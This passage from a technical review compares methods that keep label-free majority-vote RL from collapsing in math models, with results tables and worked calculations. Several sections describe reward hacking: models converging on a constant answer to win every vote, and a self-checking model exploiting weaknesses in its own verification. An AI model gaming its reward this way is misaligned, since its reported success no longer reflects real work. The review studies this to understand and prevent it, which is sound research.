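| Agreement near 1 | late collapse on large training sets | the easy third of DAPO, 32 questions, AIME 2024 | the peak itself |
| KL divergence from the start | the turn in accuracy on DAPO | likely with a fixed threshold | a change confined to the final answer |
| Token entropy | random text when it rose, templates when it fell | falls in healthy training too | no single direction fits all collapses |
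| Length and repetition | padding, added problems, very short responses | shorter responses on easy problems as accuracy rose | ordinary reasoning with a constant answer |
| Reasoning compared with the answer | the constant 0 at step 846 | mistakes by the judge | consistent reasoning to a wrong answer |
| Pooled answer entropy | a constant answer, by calculation | questions with the same correct answer | balanced but wrong answers |
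| Flip rate | questions settling before accuracy dropped | questions settling on correct answers | models that solve almost nothing |
| Simulation before training | high-risk runs of a small network | few | 17 collapses from a start that looked safe |
| Model Collapse Step, with answers | which of seven models gained more from correct answers | none reported | the peak, which comes much earlier |

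Some of these signals detect failures that others miss. Pooled entropy detects a model that always answers 0, which the average KL divergence could miss. Comparing the reasoning with the answers detects a balanced set of arbitrary answers if the reasoning doesn't support them. None of the signals that work without labels detects a model that reasons fluently to a different wrong answer for every question.

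### Two answer keys for the same outputs

Combining more label-free signals can't establish whether a model's answers are correct. Imagine two label-free runs with the same starting model, questions and random numbers, but different answer keys that training never uses. The runs produce identical responses at every step, so their agreement, KL divergence, entropy, length, pooled entropy and flip rate are also identical. If one key matches all the answers the model has settled on and the other contradicts them all, accuracy is 100% in one run and 0% in the other. No rule based only on the outputs can judge both runs correctly.

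Only one answer key is mathematically correct, but recognizing it takes knowledge that the signals don't contain. A person uses such knowledge to reject 18 because 360 has 24 divisors, and so does a judge model that works out the problem. The signals are useful when the outputs contradict every plausible key. For example, no plausible key gives 1 as the answer to both the perfect squares question and the sum of cubes question. Eight different answers to eight different questions raise no such contradiction, and even a model that answers every paraphrase of a question the same way could be giving the same wrong answer each time.

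The reward also doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) study rewards that depend only on how often each answer occurs in a group, so swapping the names of two answers doesn't change the reward. They prove that, when a model trains on a single question with exact gradients, adding exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the order of the answers' probabilities. This exploration can keep the correct answer among the samples, but it can't make it more probable than a wrong majority answer. In their experiments with free-form answers, they count a problem as collapsed when one answer makes up at least 95% of the readable responses, whether or not that answer is correct.

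If the majority answer to each question stays the same, accuracy can fall only by a limited amount. A larger fall requires some majority answers to change. Sampling the same questions repeatedly during training would show that a majority answer had changed from 18 to 24, for example, but not whether either answer was correct.

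## Changes to the reward that delay or prevent the fall

In majority-vote training, the model's own answers set the labels for the next update. Several groups have changed one part of this loop at a time. If a change stops accuracy from falling, the part they changed was probably needed for the fall. A weak KL penalty, a different temperature or fewer rollouts leave the loop intact and mostly affect when accuracy falls.

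### Labels stored before training

Shafayat and colleagues used the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B to label every question once by majority vote, then trained the model to match those labels. The labels therefore did not depend on the model's outputs during training. Training was much more stable than with ordinary majority voting, and accuracy was comparable.

The stored labels should contain about as many errors as the votes at the start of an ordinary run, because the same model produced both. So wrong labels alone don't seem to cause the collapse; the labels also have to change with the model. A model that answers 1 to every question is rewarded only where the stored label is 1. If that is 2% of the questions, its average reward is 0.02, instead of the 1 it would get if the labels came from its current votes.

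Accuracy can still fall a little with stored labels, as it did in the earlier example with fixed majorities. Shafayat and colleagues describe the run as stable but don't state how many steps it lasted, so accuracy could still fall in a longer run.

### Labels from a paraphrased question

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposed two other sources of labels. (This is a different group from those behind CoVo and *No Free Lunch*.) The first source is a paraphrase of each question, written before training by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. At each step, the model being trained writes eight rollouts for the original question and eight for the paraphrase. The majority answer to the paraphrase becomes the label for the original, and vice versa.

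A paraphrase of the question about the divisors of 360 could ask how many ordered pairs of positive whole numbers have the product 360. The answer to both questions is 24. If five of eight rollouts answer 18 to the original but most answer 24 to the paraphrase, the two correct rollouts for the original now earn the reward. If the model makes the same counting mistake on both questions, both labels are 18 and the paraphrase doesn't help.

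The paraphrase version was stable on the 7,500 MATH problems but still collapsed on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,100 English questions from DAPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MATH questions may allow more varied paraphrases. But swapping labels can only correct mistakes that depend on the wording. A model that answers 1 to both phrasings produces two labels of 1 and earns the full reward on each, however varied the paraphrases are.

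Even on MATH, most of the gain in scores came from training on more phrasings, and swapping the labels added little. Qwen3-8B-Base reached 89.8% on GSM8K after ordinary voting on the original questions, 93.5% after ordinary voting on originals and paraphrases together, and 93.7% with swapped labels.

### Labels from a slower copy of the model

The second source is a teacher, a copy of the model that changes more slowly than the model itself. The teacher writes eight responses of its own to each question, and their majority answer becomes the label. After each step, the teacher moves a little towards the current model:

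new teacher = α · old teacher + (1 − α) · current model

The weight α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 along a cosine curve, so the teacher follows the model at first and hardly changes by the end. Zhang and colleagues also combined the two methods by using the teacher's votes on the paraphrase.

The training runs used 128 questions per step and covered Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO-14k.

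| Source of the labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| Current model (ordinary voting) | 78.6% | 91.7% | 50.0% | 11.3% |
| Current model, on the paraphrase | 78.4% | 88.0% | 51.2% | 11.9% |
| Original model, never updated | 78.0% | 88.4% | 51.7% | 15.9% |
| Slow copy | 80.6% | 94.0% | 54.4% | 16.4% |
| Slow copy, on the paraphrase | 81.6% | 92.3% | 53.8% | 17.7% |
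| Correct answers | 86.6% | 87.2% | 61.8% | 24.6% |

The slow copy did better than ordinary voting on all four tests. It also did better than training on correct answers on GSM8K, but that result is probably weak evidence about mathematical ability. Before training, the model solved 72.4% of MATH-500 but only 27.8% of GSM8K, which is much easier, and this suggests it had trouble with the format. On the two competition tests, training on correct answers was still clearly better.

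The scores probably understate the difference in stability. Zhang and colleagues report that the model trained with ordinary voting collapsed on DAPO-14k, but a collapsed model could not score 91.7% on GSM8K, so the table presumably uses a checkpoint from before the collapse. The difference is visible in label accuracy, which rose briefly with ordinary voting and then dropped to nearly zero. It rose steadily with the slow copy and stayed almost flat with a teacher that never changed.

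In one example, the model trained by ordinary voting correctly simplifies a nested fraction to 109/33 and adds 109 and 33 to get 142, but then gives 0 as its final answer. The models trained with either new label source answer 142.

The frozen teacher in this comparison is nearly the same as labels stored before training, except that it votes again each time a question recurs. Its results support Shafayat and colleagues' finding that labels independent of the current model prevent the collapse, at least for a while. But Shafayat and colleagues saw no clear loss from keeping the labels fixed, whereas Zhang and colleagues mostly got lower scores with the frozen teacher than with one that could improve.

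The DAPO-14k curves cover about 300 steps, or 2.7 passes, and the slow copy stayed stable throughout. Part of this stability comes from the schedule. In a run of 300 steps, the original model still makes up a little over a fifth of the teacher at the end. If the current model began answering 1 to everything at step 250, that change would contribute less than 2% of the final teacher. If it began at step 100, it would contribute almost half. (These are shares of the average, and the effect on the teacher's answers could be larger or smaller.)

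If the same schedule were stretched over 1,000 steps, the original model would make up less than 1% of the teacher, and the labels would have much more time to converge with the model on the same error. The stable run therefore doesn't rule out a later fall in accuracy, and the protection would be weaker in a longer run.

### A bonus for rare answers

Another approach keeps the current model's vote but also pays for disagreement. Hwang and Hwang studied a bonus that depends on how rare an answer is in its group. If N of the G rollouts for a question give the same answer, each of them receives

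bonus = c · log(G/N)

where the coefficient c sets the strength. To prevent lock-in, the bonus has to outweigh the majority reward when only one rollout still disagrees.

Suppose that 15 of 16 rollouts agree. Each majority rollout gets a reward of 1 plus a bonus of c · log(16/15), and the other rollout gets only its bonus, c · log 16. The bonuses differ by c · log 15, so the rare answer gets the higher reward if c exceeds 1/log 15, about 0.37. With c = 0.3, the rewards are 1.02 for the majority and 0.83 for the rare answer. With c = 0.4, they are 1.03 and 1.11. When one rollout in a group of G disagrees with the rest, the threshold is 1/log(G − 1), which falls as G grows because a single dissenting answer is rarer in a larger group.

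This calculation assumes that the bonus is added to the reward before the update divides by the group's standard deviation. The division then scales the bonus and the majority reward equally, so it doesn't change which is larger. If the training code adds the bonus afterwards, the division enlarges only the majority reward. The standard deviation of rewards that are all 0 or 1 is at most 0.5, so the difference of 1 between a majority and a minority rollout becomes at least 2. When 15 of 16 rollouts agree, the difference becomes 4.1.

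| Coefficient needed | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus added before the division | 0.514 | 0.369 | 0.291 | 0.241 |
| Added after it, answers still varied | 1.375 | 0.938 | 0.705 | 0.565 |
| Added after it, nearly locked in | 1.554 | 1.526 | 1.674 | 1.946 |

If a model's answers still vary, a bonus added after the division must be two to three times larger. Undoing lock-in takes a bonus three to eight times as large. The values in the second row are for free-form answers and are slightly higher when there are ten possible answers. All the values assume that the model is trained on a single question, with one leading answer and the others equally likely.

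The predicted thresholds matched the test results well. Hwang and Hwang first used ten-option questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered with a single letter. Every run that started from varied answers locked in when the coefficient was 0.8 times the predicted threshold, and none did when it was about 1.2 times the threshold.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems with written solutions and groups of eight. They used the correct answers to choose the problems so that the initial majority was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they could assess had locked in, depending on the random seed. When they added the bonus before the division with c = 0.6, the share was below 2% in all six seeds. Adding the same bonus after the division had almost no effect, with 62% to 77% locked in. Tests with other coefficients placed one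 threshold between 0.45 and 0.6 and the other between 1.2 and 1.8, in line with the theory.

Whether this helped depends on how one measures accuracy. Pass@32 is the probability that at least one of 32 responses is correct.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.354 | – | 0.603 |
| Voting without a bonus | 0.481 | 0.561 | 0.526 |
| Voting with a bonus | 0.365 | 0.710 | 0.569 |

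With the bonus, the model could still produce correct answers on many more problems, but almost all the improvement in single-response accuracy disappeared. The last column shows accuracy when a separate model, trained to score solution steps, picks one of the 32 responses. By this measure, the bonus was better than ordinary voting. The untrained model was better than both, so on these problems, someone with a good way to choose among responses would have done better not to train.

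Hwang and Hwang use "collapse" to mean lock-in, but accuracy in their run without a bonus was well above its starting value at step 200, after about 25 visits to each problem. The experiment therefore shows that a bonus can prevent lock-in for that long, but not whether it would prevent the late fall seen on DAPO. The accuracy of Ding's small network fell to chance even with a bonus that kept its answers balanced.

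A bonus of this kind treats all answers alike, so it can't correct a wrong majority, according to Hwang and Hwang's proof for a single question. Two equally probable answers receive equal updates, so they stay equally probable. For 24 to overtake 18, the two would first have to become equally probable, and they would then remain so.

Real training can avoid this result because votes are noisy and questions share parameters. In the single-letter test, the leading answer did change on some locked-in questions. But the bonus doesn't make such a change more likely to favour the correct answer.

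### Rewards for unusual reasoning

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EVOL-RL, a method that rewards variety in the reasoning rather than in the final answer. The method first takes a majority vote, then converts the text of each rollout into a vector and measures how similar the rollouts are. A rollout counts as novel if it differs from both the average of its own group (majority or minority) and its closest match among all the rollouts.

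Novelty changes the reward only within fixed limits. Majority rollouts earn between 0.5 and 1, and minority rollouts between −1 and −0.5. In the divisor example, even the most unusual solution ending in 24 would earn −0.5, less than the 0.5 earned by the most ordinary solution ending in 18. EVOL-RL therefore doesn't change which answer wins the vote, and mainly spreads the reward over different ways of reaching that answer.

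Unlike ordinary voting, EVOL-RL still trains on a question when all rollouts agree, because it rescales their novelty scores to span 0.5 to 1, even if the solutions are nearly identical.

EVOL-RL also has an entropy bonus, which keeps the next-token distributions spread out, and a looser upper limit on each update, which lets rare, highly rewarded rollouts gain probability faster. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, and removed the method's parts one at a time in runs with the smaller model. The table gives pass@1 and pass@16 on AIME 2025, whose questions were not used in training.

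| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Trained on MATH-500 | Trained on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% / 30.0% | 5.5% / 30.0% |
| Ordinary voting | 7.2% / 29.9% | 4.6% / 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 16.1% / 41.9% | 17.1% / 42.0% |
| EVOL-RL without novelty | 11.1% / 34.8% | 15.9% / 37.4% |
| EVOL-RL without the looser limit | 11.4% / 31.3% | 8.1% / 31.1% |
| EVOL-RL without the entropy bonus | 14.7% / 34.3% | 6.6% / 27.8% |

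EVOL-RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas Hwang and Hwang's rare-answer bonus raised pass@32 but lowered pass@1. The novelty term accounts for only part of EVOL-RL's gain. After training on AIME 2024, removing that term lowered pass@1 by about one point, while removing either of the method's other parts lowered it by nine or more.

The scores on AIME 2024 itself show that lock-in can be complete. After training with ordinary voting on its 30 problems, pass@1 and pass@16 were both 16.7%. The two scores can be equal only if the model solves each problem either every time or never, so it always solved the same five problems and never solved the other 25. Before training, pass@1 was 10.0% and pass@16 was 32.4%. With EVOL-RL, they reached 20.6% and 40.9%, respectively.

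Paraphrasing did not have the same effect. In a comparison of methods trained on MATH-500 with the same settings, Co-Reward, which also votes across paraphrases, raised pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 10.0% to 13.6% but lowered pass@16 from 32.4% to 25.9%.

Zhou and colleagues support their design with a theorem about an objective that adds a reward for dissimilar solutions. If this added reward is small enough, the model that maximizes the objective gives only correct solutions and uses every kind of correct solution. The theorem assumes that the main reward measures correctness, so it doesn't cover the effect of rewarding novelty when the vote picks a wrong answer.

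The main EVOL-RL experiments used AIME 2024, MATH-500 and the MATH training problems. Ordinary voting has often remained stable on these sets, and it still improved pass@1 in most of this comparison. The results are good evidence that EVOL-RL slows the loss of alternative solutions, but they don't rule out a later fall in accuracy on a larger and harder set such as DAPO, where a constant answer would still win every vote.

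### A model that checks its own arithmetic

He et al. based the reward on the model's check of its own answer instead of on agreement. In a Countdown puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 3, 5 and 9 to reach 24. Finding 3 · 5 + 9 may take several attempts, but checking it takes one calculation. After the model writes an expression, it is prompted again to judge whether the expression is correct, and its yes or no becomes the reward.

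He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. Reward accuracy fell at around step 200, which they attribute to the model exploiting weaknesses in its own checks. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the true reward kept rising. Both models also reached higher accuracy than with the trajectory-level entropy reward.

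A reward accuracy just above 0.5 is only slightly better than chance, but Wilson and colleagues found that random errors in the reward barely changed the average direction of an update. Training can therefore succeed with many wrong verdicts if the errors have no common pattern.

In this experiment, the model still supplied its own reward, but the reward's accuracy rose again after the dip. A judge that changes during training is therefore not enough to cause a lasting fall. What the judge responds to seems to matter. A vote depends only on how many rollouts share an answer, while the check can depend on whether the arithmetic works.

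He et al. class this as an external reward and argue that such rewards do not get worse as the model changes. That is true when a program evaluates the expression, but not necessarily when a language model judges it. A model that approved everything it wrote would earn the full reward, just as a model that always answers 1 does under a vote. The check also worked with only one of two prompts for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with both, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%.

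The comparison did not include majority voting, so it can't separate the effect of checking from the effect of the easier task. Training continued long enough after step 200 to show the recovery, but a later fall is still possible. A fair test would have to run for at least about 1,000 steps, which is how long majority voting lasted with its most stable settings.
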